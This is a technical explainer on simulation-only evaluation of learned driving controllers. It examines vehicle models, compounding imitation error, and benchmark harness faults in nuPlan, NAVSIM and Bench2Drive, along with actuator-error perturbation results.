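# What simulation-only tests of learned driving controllers miss: actuation error, delay, road friction and noisy sensing

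## How a learned driving controller works and how it is scored

A learned driving controller, which researchers call a policy, is a neural network trained to drive. It takes in camera images, or a list of the objects around the car, and outputs either a path for the next few seconds or steering, throttle and brake commands. Researchers mostly compare policies in simulators because testing on real roads, though the most realistic option, is unsafe, as *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out. The simulated car usually follows the policy's output exactly, on a road with good grip and with accurate measurements of everything nearby. In ordinary driving, a physical car has play in the steering and a computer that takes time to produce an answer, and it may also have wet leaves under the tyres or a camera that has slipped a degree out of line.

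### Once round the control loop

The ego vehicle is the one that the policy under test drives. Software combines readings from its cameras, lidar (a laser scanner), radar, satellite receiver and speed sensors into a state estimate, which gives the car's position, heading and speed and the positions of other road users. End-to-end policies skip much of this step and work directly from the sensor data. Noise, bias and missing frames enter the control loop through the sensor readings.

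The policy then computes its output while the car keeps moving. End-to-end latency is the time from when a sensor frame is captured to when the resulting command reaches the actuator. At 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 metres during a latency of 0.1 seconds.

If a learned policy outputs a trajectory, a tracking controller has to turn it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, describe a typical setup, but with a conventional planner instead of a learned policy. The planner issues a new trajectory ten times a second. The tracking controller runs a hundred times a second and corrects speed with a PID rule, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Such controllers usually take no account of obstacles. They are designed to follow the trajectory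 on the assumption that it is safe within some margin.

The commands then go to the actuators, which are the steering motor, the brakes and the drivetrain. An actuator may do nothing for a moment after a command (its dead time), then respond slowly, or settle slightly off the requested value. Actuation error is the difference between the commanded and the executed steering, throttle or brake. The tyres then turn wheel angle and torque into force on the road. The friction coefficient μ limits this force, and is defined as the largest tyre force a surface supports divided by the load on the tyre. The car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats.

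Errors from actuation, delay, road friction and sensing reach the policy mixed together. If the next frame places the car 30 cm left of its intended position, the steering may have turned less than commanded, the road may be slippery, or the position estimate may be wrong and the car may be exactly where it should be. One frame isn't enough to identify the cause, and the right response depends on which it is.

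### Two kinds of output, two ways to learn

When a policy outputs a trajectory, the tracking controller corrects part of the actuation error before the policy observes it. A test result therefore measures the policy and the tracking controller together, and a different tracking controller can change it. The combination can also fail in a way that neither component shows alone. A planner that ignores tyre limits can request a path that the car cannot physically follow, and Polack and colleagues warn that the tracking controller then fails however well it is tuned. A policy that outputs commands directly has no tracking controller, so it can correct actuation error only through its next decision.

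Most driving policies learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert (a human, or a planning program with privileged access to the simulator) and train the network to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. Chitta, Packer and colleagues call this the dominant approach in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, and training adjusts it to increase a numerical reward that rises with progress and falls with crashes. Combining the two methods is common.

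A cloned policy is trained on the states that the expert reached, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from the simulated consequences of its own actions. If the simulated brakes always respond instantly, the reinforcement-learned policy learns to brake late. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, lists robustness among the field's critical challenges under any of these training methods.

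### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test plays a recording to the policy and scores how closely its output matches the recorded driver's actions. Nothing carries out the policy's commands, so if it outputs a steering angle two degrees too far left, the next frame still shows the car where the human driver put it. Actuation error, friction and delayed response therefore cannot affect the result.

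In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next. Such a test needs a simulator or a real vehicle, plus a harness, which is the benchmark code around the policy. The harness consists of the vehicle model, the tracking controller, the sensor feed and the scoring. Closed-loop testing can in principle cover actuation error, delay, road friction and noisy sensing, but whether a given benchmark does so depends on what its harness simulates.

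### What a driving score counts

The public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how a closed-loop score works. For each route, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiply the percentage of the route completed, R, by an infraction penalty, P:

```
driving score = R × P,    P = 1 / (1 + Σ c·n)
```

Here n is the number of infractions of one type and c is its weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light has P = 1/2.1 and scores about 48 out of 100. The leaderboard score is the mean over all routes.

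The formula is fairly new. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied a factor for every infraction instead, for instance 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle. A single infraction costs about the same under both rules, but repeated ones do not. Take a policy that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route and compute its score if it stops after each fifth:

| Share of route driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
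|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under the old rule, this policy scores highest if it stops at 40%. Participants had realized this and were timing their stops to maximize their scores, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. It advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

The new rule can still give very different driving the same score. A car that stops a fifth of the way along the route without an infraction scores 20, as does one that finishes the route after hitting four pedestrians. The score also doesn't measure how close the car came to a collision or how much it wandered within its lane. Two policies can both score 100 when one passes every parked car with a metre to spare and the other with ten centimetres, because ten centimetres is enough in a simulator where the car goes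 exactly where the policy sends it.

### The kinematic bicycle model

The harness has to compute where the car goes after each command. The cheapest way that still looks like a car is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one, does the same at the rear, and computes motion from geometry alone. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, write it as follows:

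```
ẋ = v cos(ψ + β)
ẏ = v sin(ψ + β)
ψ̇ = (v / l_r) sin β
v̇ = a
β = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) · tan δ )
```

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The centre of mass is at (x, y), ψ is the heading and v is the speed. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r, and β is the angle between the car's long axis and its direction of travel. The inputs are the acceleration a and the front steering angle δ.

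The model does not include mass, tyre forces or the friction coefficient μ. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) states the underlying assumption that each tyre moves exactly where it points, with zero slip angle, which is accurate only at low speed. In this form, the model also takes the steering angle as an input, so the wheels reach the commanded angle the instant the command arrives, with no dead time, lag or offset unless these are added explicitly.

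At a given steering angle, the model's turning radius is the same at every speed, because v/ψ̇ simplifies to l_r / sin β. For a saloon with the axle distances that Kong and colleagues give for a Hyundai Azera (1.105 m and 1.738 m), a steering angle of 5° produces a circle of about 32.5 m radius. At 5 m/s that is a gentle turn, with a lateral acceleration of 0.8 m/s². At 30 m/s the simulated car follows the same circle without sliding, because the model's equations do not represent sliding. The lateral acceleration is then nearly 28 m/s², almost three times gravity and more than any ordinary road tyre can supply.

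A dynamic vehicle model, unlike a kinematic one, computes the car's motion from forces. In the simple version that Kong and colleagues compare with a kinematic model, each axle produces a sideways force proportional to its slip angle. The car's acceleration and turning follow from these forces, its mass and its rotational inertia. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger (2017) include both kinds of model in *CommonRoad*, a collection of motion-planning benchmarks, and point out that a model with tyre slip can explain understeer and oversteer, where the car turns less or more than the steering angle implies. But in the simple dynamic model the sideways force grows with slip without limit, so the tyres never lose grip, as in the kinematic model.

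Each model is therefore valid only up to a certain lateral acceleration. Polack and colleagues put the limit of the kinematic model at 0.5μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, so the limit falls as the road gets more slippery. The literature is less settled on the limit for the dynamic model with proportional tyre forces. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites limits of both 0.2g and 0.4g.

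### Compounding error

Even a small error that the harness leaves out can matter, because its effect often grows in a closed loop. If the car's heading is off by one degree at 15 m/s, the car drifts sideways at 26 cm per second and is about a metre out of place after four seconds. The human driver in the training data would have corrected the heading long before then, so the data contain almost no views of the road from that position. With so little training data for this state, the policy's next error tends to be larger, which moves the car further off course.

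Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in states the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps of its own driving. Independent errors would give only Tε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the argument. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers gets all the remaining steps wrong. With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive would average 0.2 wrong steps if errors were independent and about 19 if the policy never recovered from its first error. Over 40 seconds, the averages would be 0.4 and about 71.

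The assumption that the policy is "completely lost" is pessimistic, and teaching the policy to recover weakens it. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), does this in rounds. In each round, the current policy drives, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the next policy trains on these pairs and all the earlier data. *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, trains in five such rounds. A less demanding variant disturbs the recorded demonstrations and adds the corrections.

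With this kind of training, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back within a few steps, u is a small constant and errors grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. If a mistake is irrecoverable, u can be as large as T, and growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. The proof relies on problems in which recovery is impossible.

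For driving, u depends on the car and the road as much as on the expert. A metre of drift is easy to correct on dry asphalt if the steering responds promptly, but may be impossible to correct on ice. A policy that has practised recovery has done so on only one simulated car, and the bound does not apply to a different car.

Those results also count each action as either right or wrong, which suits steering poorly because no network matches a human's steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, redo the analysis for continuous actions and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose policy stabilises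 that system but not the other. The learner cannot tell from its data which system it is controlling, so whatever it learns from the expert will destabilise one of them.

This is a worst-case construction and does not predict how any particular car will behave. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that the failure can be avoided with expert data spread widely enough around the usual path, or with policies that commit to several actions at a time. For driving, the result means that a learner can copy the expert closely and still fail because it does not know how the vehicle responds.

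Domain randomisation trains the policy on many variants of the vehicle and road. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws parameters such as vehicle mass, friction, steering lag and sensor noise at random from set ranges. Recovery training, by contrast, varies only the states of one car. The policy may learn cautious behaviour that works tolerably across all the variants or, if its input includes enough recent history, it may learn to infer from the car's responses which variant it is driving. Neither outcome gives any assurance outside the chosen ranges, or for effects that the simulator does not model.

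### What a high score establishes

Benchmarks normally run in a nominal condition, meaning the test harness's unperturbed setting. A high score there means that the policy, tracking controller and vehicle model together completed the test routes with few infractions. It does not show how much margin they had, or whether the policy can recover when the car responds differently. To find out, a tester has to apply perturbations, which are controlled changes to the nominal condition with a stated type and severity, and measure how much the score drops.

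*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which deals with motion controllers in general, describes evaluation on a single-track (bicycle) model as the accepted state of the art. The paper finds existing work insufficient to establish how the choice of vehicle model affects closed-loop results. It remains unclear how well a high score under nominal conditions predicts the same policy's performance in a car that responds late and imprecisely, on a road with less grip, with sensors that are sometimes wrong.

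## What the standard benchmarks assume about the vehicle, the road and the sensors

Researchers mostly use nuPlan to test planners that take object lists as input, and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, to test end-to-end policies in closed loop. The benchmarks NAVSIM and Waymax, like nuPlan, draw on recordings of real traffic. All four leave out much of what can go wrong between a command and its effect. In the table, LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator, a tracking controller that approximates the vehicle by linear equations and picks the commands that best balance tracking error against control effort.

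| Benchmark | How a command becomes motion | Can friction vary? | What the policy observes | Does computing time delay the command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Trajectory → LQR → kinematic bicycle model | No | Exact positions of road users, and a map | No |
| NAVSIM | One 4-second trajectory → LQR → kinematic bicycle model | No | Recorded camera and lidar data, own speed and acceleration | No |
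| Waymax | Bicycle model, or direct displacement of the car | No | Exact positions of road users, and a map | No |
| Bench2Drive (in CARLA) | Waypoints → PID controller → steering, throttle and brake → CARLA's vehicle physics | In CARLA, yes; the protocol has no low-friction condition | Simulated camera and lidar data, and a route target | No |

### What each benchmark simulates

A nuPlan test takes a 15-second scene from a real recording and lets the planner drive one of the cars. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Most planners return a trajectory, because the 2023 nuPlan challenge required one. An LQR controller converts the trajectory into an acceleration and a steering rate, and a kinematic bicycle model uses these to move the car. This version of the model takes a steering rate rather than an angle, so the wheels take time to turn. But it has no friction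 coefficient (μ), so it cannot represent a slippery road.

A planner's score on nuPlan also does not depend on how long it takes to compute a plan. Jaeger and colleagues timed several planners on the same machine. PLUTO, which combines a learned planner with rule-based scoring, took 237 ms per step, although the simulation advances in steps of 100 ms. It still scored 92.6 out of 100, because the simulation pauses while the planner computes. A real car moving at 15 m/s would travel 3.6 metres in that time.

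*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test that requires less computation. The policy receives real camera and lidar recordings and commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. The harness then runs the LQR controller and the bicycle model ten times a second, while the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. The sensor data contain real camera and lidar noise, which none of the other three benchmarks can provide. But the policy cannot respond to anything that happens after its first frame, so adding a steering offset to the vehicle model would mainly test how well the LQR controller copes with it.

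Waymax uses a different dataset and runs on graphics processors. Its users can choose a bicycle model or let the policy move the car directly by the displacement it requests. Jaeger and colleagues consider its strengths and weaknesses otherwise the same as nuPlan's, but add that the public data lack the route information a proper simulation needs. Several research groups therefore gave the policy the human driver's recorded path as a guide. If that path is detailed enough, the policy has hardly any steering left to work out.

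CARLA computes motion with a game engine's physics, so its cars have mass and their tyres can slide. Its friction triggers change tyre grip within a chosen stretch of road, so a researcher could run the same route at several friction levels. The official Bench2Drive protocol instead runs each route once under one set of conditions and reports a driving score, a success rate, an efficiency measure and a comfort measure. The CARLA leaderboard's scenario list includes a control-loss event, in which a bad patch of road disturbs the car and the policy has to return it to its lane. This event tests recovery from a disturbance, but it does not measure how performance falls as grip or steering accuracy gets worse.

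A more detailed vehicle model is not necessarily realistic. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for comfortable driving under CARLA's physics, so they set wide comfort limits when they trained their policy, CaRL. Their braking limit was 20 m/s², about twice gravitational acceleration, compared with 4.05 m/s² in nuPlan, where the limit comes from human driving.

CARLA's clock also runs independently of real time. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' training set-ups, each copy of the simulator produced six frames per real second, while each simulated second contains twenty frames. A policy could take a second to process each frame, and simulated pedestrians would not move until it finished.

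### How much the tracking controller is worth

A test harness affects the score even without perturbations. Jaeger and colleagues showed this by running the human driver's recorded trajectory through nuPlan in the 1,118 scenes known as Val14, changing only the tracking controller. One alternative was iterative LQR, which recomputes its linear approximation around each new solution. This makes it track more accurately but takes more computation. The other was perfect tracking, which places the car on the recorded path.

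nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. It is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalties for serious faults such as an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. Surrounding traffic either replays the recording or reacts to the ego vehicle through a simple car-following rule.

| Tracking of the human trajectory | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reactive traffic |
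|---|---|---|
| Standard LQR | 93.53 | 80.32 |
| Iterative LQR | 96.24 | 82.05 |
| Perfect tracking | 96.39 | 82.02 |

The human plan is identical in every row, so the controller alone accounts for the 2.7-point difference between the first two scores in recorded traffic. Part of the loss reflects a serious failure, in which the car leaves the drivable area. This happened in about 2% of scenes (about 23 of the 1,118) with the standard controller and in about five scenes with iterative LQR.

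Scores are much lower in reactive traffic for a different reason. The replayed human cannot respond to cars that now behave differently from the recording, so there are more collisions whichever controller is used. It is therefore worth checking which traffic a human score comes from before using it as a ceiling. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) lists a human score of 93.68 in a table of reactive results, which is close to the score Jaeger and colleagues measured in recorded traffic.

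On nuPlan, 2.7 points is a large difference. In recorded traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 92.84, and Diffusion Planner, a leading imitation-learned planner, scores 89.62. A version of CaRL that Jaeger and colleagues tuned to nuPlan's metric scores 93.87, higher than the human with the standard controller but lower than the human with the better one. CaRL outputs acceleration and steering directly, so it doesn't use the LQR controller that lowers the human's score by those 2.7 points.

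Ghosh and colleagues made the same change of controller with a learned planner, LAD, which builds on a small language model. LAD scored 78.40 on Val14 in reactive traffic with the standard controller and 82.47 with iterative LQR. They attribute the lower score to a mismatch between training and testing. LAD learned to reproduce the human's trajectory as a set of points, and its training did not account for how the controller would follow them. Switching to iterative LQR moves LAD from below PLUTO's learned component, which scores 80.01 in their table, to above it. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not rerun PLUTO with iterative LQR, so these scores do not settle which planner is better.

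The standard controller also lowers the two trajectories' scores by different amounts. In reactive traffic, switching to iterative LQR adds 4.1 points to LAD's score but only 1.7 to the human's. Two planners tested in the same harness can therefore lose different shares of their scores to it. A smooth trajectory that respects the car's limits is easy for the controller to follow, while a jagged one may lose many points.

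Both groups conclude that simulators should leave the choice of controller to the researcher. That would make comparisons between planners fairer, but it would not make the simulated car more like a physical one. Iterative LQR comes within 0.15 points of perfect tracking in simulation, where the vehicle follows a few known equations. A physical car has worn joints, changing loads and varying grip, so no controller has an exact model of it. Removing tracking error from the benchmark also removes the only actuation error the policy encountered there.

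### Steering overrides and other faults in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive's default controller has a larger and less obvious effect. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines how it turns a policy's waypoints into steering. The controller computes one angle towards a point about four metres along the policy's path and another towards the route target, a point on the planned route that the harness supplies for navigation. It steers towards the route target instead of the point on the policy's path whenever the route-target angle is smaller or the tracking error is large.

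The rule was meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half of frames. The harness corrects the steering if the policy drifts to the left, and it may pick a gentler angle that leads into an obstacle the policy was swerving to avoid. Errors that should build up in a closed-loop test may therefore never accumulate.

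Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed the override and reran two widely cited end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, on ten development routes. They then corrected the placement of the route target, a second fault. The target was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but during evaluation UniAD's target was typically 65 metres away, and in 13.7% of frames it was behind the car.

| Driving score on ten routes | Default harness | Override removed | Route target also corrected |
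|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |

When UniAD had to steer for itself, its score fell by almost two thirds and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score hardly changed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also ran a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route target. It scored 48.57, within five points of both models' scores under the default harness.

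Ten routes is a small sample, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the variation between CARLA runs of the same model at about 5 points. VAD's gain from the corrected target could therefore be partly luck, but UniAD's loss of 34 points is far too large to be explained by this variation.

The drop in scores looks smaller on the full 220 routes. With both corrections, UniAD scores 37.58 and VAD 46.18. The published scores that Wang and colleagues collected are 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different runs, but VAD ranks above UniAD with the corrections, the reverse of their published order. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' statement that UniAD reaches about half of its default score applies only to the ten routes.

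Of the eight models in the audit, only UniAD and VAD pass their waypoints to the default controller, so the override cannot affect the other six. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check whether the misplaced route target affects them.

Bench2Drive's comfort score almost always counts ordinary driving as uncomfortable, because its code misapplies nuPlan's limits on acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning. The code assumes ten measurements per second, but CARLA logs twenty, which doubles every computed jerk. It compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates about 57 times too large. It also smooths over too short a window and uses the turning rate where it should use that rate's derivative.

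A car that stands still, on the other hand, passes every check. The metric divides a drive into one-second pieces, so every second that a car is stuck counts as comfortable until the run ends. Across the eight models, the comfort score correlates at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD have the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and both stand still for nearly half the time.

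Repairing the calculation lowers the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then scored comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, which lowered it to 0.06. They note that this second drop only confirms that the change works as designed. The new metric does change the ranking. SparseDriveV2, which had the lowest comfort score of the eight models at 7.75, rises to 50.28, ahead of four others.

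These faults in the comfort metric matter for any test with perturbations. If the steering responds late or inexactly, the car may weave within its lane. The driving score does not measure this weaving, but a comfort metric should detect it. Under the original comfort metric, a policy that weaves in response to poor steering and one that drives smoothly would both be rated uncomfortable, and a policy that stops altogether would be rated best.

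### When two benchmarks agree

One way to check a benchmark is to see whether another benchmark ranks the same policies in the same order. Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM and Bench2Drive this way, using published results for eight methods. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The older measure, average distance from the human's path, had a correlation of only −0.36 with the CARLA driving score across seven methods. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should mean a better score, but one this weak could easily arise by chance with only seven methods.

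The result supports using NAVSIM as a lower-compute stand-in for Bench2Drive. The audit's correction to UniAD's score would not change the correlation, because UniAD is last of the eight methods on both benchmarks and would stay last with its corrected score of 37.58. The other seven methods would need their own check.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the disagreements is less convincing. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, and they attribute the drop to CARLA's penalties for slow driving. But by their own account, the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. They also list converting trajectories into vehicle commands as a source of error that NAVSIM lacks, although *NAVSIM* describes an LQR controller that does this.

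Neither NAVSIM nor Bench2Drive varies grip, steering accuracy or delay in a controlled way, so a policy that depends on instant, exact steering can do well on both. The 0.90 correlation between their scores is therefore evidence that NAVSIM predicts Bench2Drive results, but not that either predicts behaviour in a car with a sticky steering rack.

### The case for idealised benchmarks

Researchers have good reasons to simulate a car that executes commands perfectly, since planning is hard enough to study by itself. Ghosh and colleagues give the policy exact object positions because they want to know whether language training improves planning, and adding a camera system would also test perception. The same reasoning applies to the vehicle. Pulling out in front of a lorry is a bad decision on any road surface, and random steering errors would only make the planner's mistake harder to see.

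Simple simulators are also fast. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on 500 million samples in nuPlan but stopped at 300 million in CARLA, which took a week on eight GPUs. Simple simulators also make runs easier to compare because less varies between them. If the same model's score already differs by about 5 points between CARLA runs, adding random perturbations would require more runs to detect a difference between two policies.

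The strongest argument for a kinematic model is that a policy does not control the wheels of a production car directly. The power steering has its own feedback loop, which measures the wheel angle and corrects it. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking. Electronic stability control compares how fast the car is turning with how fast it should turn for the current steering input, and brakes individual wheels when the two differ. On a dry road at moderate speed, these systems keep the car's motion close to what the policy commands, so a kinematic model may describe the car's response fairly well.

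Polack and colleagues limit the kinematic model to sideways accelerations below 0.5μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The nuPlan comfort metric accepts sideways accelerations of up to 4.89 m/s², a figure that comes from human drivers. The model is valid over that whole range only if μ is at least about 1.0, which means excellent grip. With μ at 0.3, the limit is about 1.5 m/s², which a car exceeds in a bend of 30 metres radius at 25 km/h.

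Low-level systems also cannot create grip. Stability control can stop a skid from getting worse, but it cannot shorten the braking distance below what the tyres allow or reverse a decision to enter a gap that was long enough only on a dry road. Planner benchmarks are supposed to isolate decisions like this, and the right choice depends on how well the car can brake. Stability control can also make the car depart from the policy's command by braking one wheel, and training in nuPlan does not include this.

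A fixed harness makes runs repeatable, but it makes policies' scores comparable only if it helps or hinders the policies equally. The standard LQR controller lowered LAD's score by more than twice as much as it lowered the human trajectory's, and Bench2Drive's override raised UniAD's score by 34 points on the ten routes but did not raise VAD's.

An idealised benchmark can therefore show that a policy makes poor decisions under favourable conditions, which is worth knowing before anyone builds a more expensive test. It can also rank policies by their decisions if someone has checked that the harness is not doing part of the driving. It does not show how that ranking would change in a car that brakes late or slides. Jaeger and colleagues make no claim about this, and write that transfer from simulation to real cars still has to be demonstrated before reinforcement learning becomes relevant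 for real cars.

### What newer benchmarks add

Most of the recent benchmark extensions make the traffic harder but leave the car unchanged. Fail2Drive mainly adds scenarios to CARLA, and nuPlan-R mainly makes nuPlan's surrounding traffic more realistic. InterPlan, which also extends nuPlan, adds vehicles and obstacles and gives the planner new destinations.

Test14-Hard collects nuPlan scenes in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed does badly. Ghosh and colleagues raised PDM-Closed's score on these scenes from 75.19 to 80.53 by adding lane changes, continuous replanning of the route and a few smaller modifications. They conclude that many of the scenes were hard only because the original planner could not change lanes. None of the scenes involves a car that responds poorly, so a planner could solve all of them and still depend on perfect steering.

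The second version of NAVSIM comes closer to a perturbation test. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, its harness restarts the policy from disturbed positions to test whether it can recover. This covers one consequence of actuation error, a car in the wrong position, but not the error itself, because the policy produces only a single plan after each restart and never has to revise it when the car fails to follow it.

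Shift & Drift and SceneFactory-3D are among the few tests that change the vehicle or the road itself. Shift & Drift deals with errors in carrying out commands, and SceneFactory-3D deals with road friction.

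## Errors in carrying out steering, throttle and brake commands

A steering motor, an engine or a brake can fail to carry out a command exactly in several ways, and a controller that handles one kind of error may fail on another. Five simple models cover most cases. In the equations, u is the command at step k, u′ is what the actuator does, Δt is the length of a step, and ε is a new random number at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

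```
random jitter     u′(k) = u(k) + σ·ε(k)
slow drift        u′(k) = u(k) + x(k),   x(k+1) = x(k) − θ·x(k)·Δt + σ·√Δt·ε(k)
constant bias     u′(k) = u(k) + b
wrong gain        u′(k) = G·u(k)
rate limit        |u′(k) − u′(k−1)| ≤ r·Δt
```

Jitter is independent at each step, so successive errors partly cancel. In slow drift, modeled as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the error keeps most of its value from one step to the next. An error to the left therefore tends to stay to the left, typically for about 1/θ seconds, where θ is the rate at which the error decays toward zero. A constant bias does not decay. For example, misaligned wheels make the car pull to one side even when the steering command is zero.

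A gain error multiplies the command by a constant factor. If the steering delivers only 80% of the requested angle, the car still drives correctly on a straight road, where the requested angle is zero. In a bend of 30 metres radius at 10 m/s, the same car drifts about 1.3 metres off its path in two seconds if nothing corrects it. A heavy load similarly reduces the car's acceleration for a given throttle command.

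A rate limit restricts how fast an actuator can move. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these limits for the simulated car that Bench2Drive uses in CARLA. Its steering takes 0.4 seconds to go from straight ahead to full lock, and its throttle and brake take 0.1 seconds to go from zero to full. Gentle driving never reaches these limits, but a swerve around a pedestrian can, and the car then turns later than the policy intended.

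### A steering bias of one degree

Suppose the front wheels always point 1° to the left of the commanded angle. The car has a wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) of 2.8 metres and drives at 10 m/s on a straight road. In the kinematic bicycle model, its heading ψ and its sideways error y then change as follows:

```
ψ̇ = (v / L) · tan b = (10 / 2.8) · tan 1° ≈ 0.062 rad/s
y ≈ ½ · v · ψ̇ · t² = ½ · 10 · 0.062 · 2² ≈ 1.25 m after 2 s
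```

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 cm of room on each side, so it crosses the lane marking after about 1.7 seconds. The sideways error grows with the square of both speed and time. At 20 m/s it reaches 5 metres after two seconds.

In a closed loop, the controller can correct the drift caused by a constant steering bias, but proportional feedback alone leaves the car off-centre. This is the simplest correction, and it steers towards the lane centre by an angle proportional to the car's distance from it, for example 3° for every metre. If the bias is 1° to the left, the car drifts left until it is 33 cm from the centre, where the controller steers 1° to the right and cancels the bias. The car stays there because at the centre the controller would command zero, and the bias would steer the car left again.

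Doubling the feedback to 6° per metre only halves the offset, to 17 cm, and strong feedback makes a car weave if its steering responds late. A better remedy is the integral term of a PID controller, which adds up the past error. The sum keeps growing while the car is off-centre, until it supplies the missing degree of steering by itself. Another remedy is a disturbance observer, which estimates the bias from the car's motion so that the controller can subtract it.

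A learned policy that takes in only the current scene has the same weakness as proportional feedback. In the middle of a straight lane, it gives the command it learned for that position, regardless of how the wheels respond. Adding a tracking controller with an integral term may not help if every new trajectory begins at the car's current position, because the tracking error then restarts near zero with each plan and the integral term has little chance to build up.

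### Random errors in nuPlan

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how planners cope with jitter and slow drift by adding random errors to the two inputs of nuPlan's vehicle model, acceleration and steering rate. At the low, middle and high levels, the noise parameter σ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 rad/s for steering rate and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration. Drift errors decay at a rate θ of 2 per second, so each lasts about half a second.

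They ran five planners on the Val14 scenes with three random seeds. PDM-Closed is rule-based, PLUTO is partly rule-based, CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, and Diffusion Planner and PlanTF imitate human drivers. The table gives the mean scores with recorded traffic. Retention is the score under a perturbation divided by the nominal score.

| Planner | Nominal | Jitter: low | Middle | High | Drift: low | Middle | High | Retention, high drift |
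|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 93% |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 63.4 | 68% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 76.5 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 76% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 63.4 | 84.3 | 68.0 | 52.9 | 59% |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 51% |

The five planners score between 84 and 94 without noise and between 43 and 87 under high drift. Their order hardly changes. Only PLUTO and PDM-Closed swap places, and they were 0.04 points apart without noise. The noise-free scores were therefore enough to identify the best of these planners, but they did not show that PDM-Closed would end up 7 points ahead of PLUTO under high drift, or that CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed would grow from 1 point to 17.

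Results with reactive traffic are similar. Under high drift, CaRL scores 85.8 and PlanTF scores 38.7. With three seeds, the ranking of planners with close scores is somewhat uncertain. Diffusion Planner's score under high drift has a standard deviation of 7.5 points across seeds, so its position behind PLUTO is less certain than CaRL's lead.

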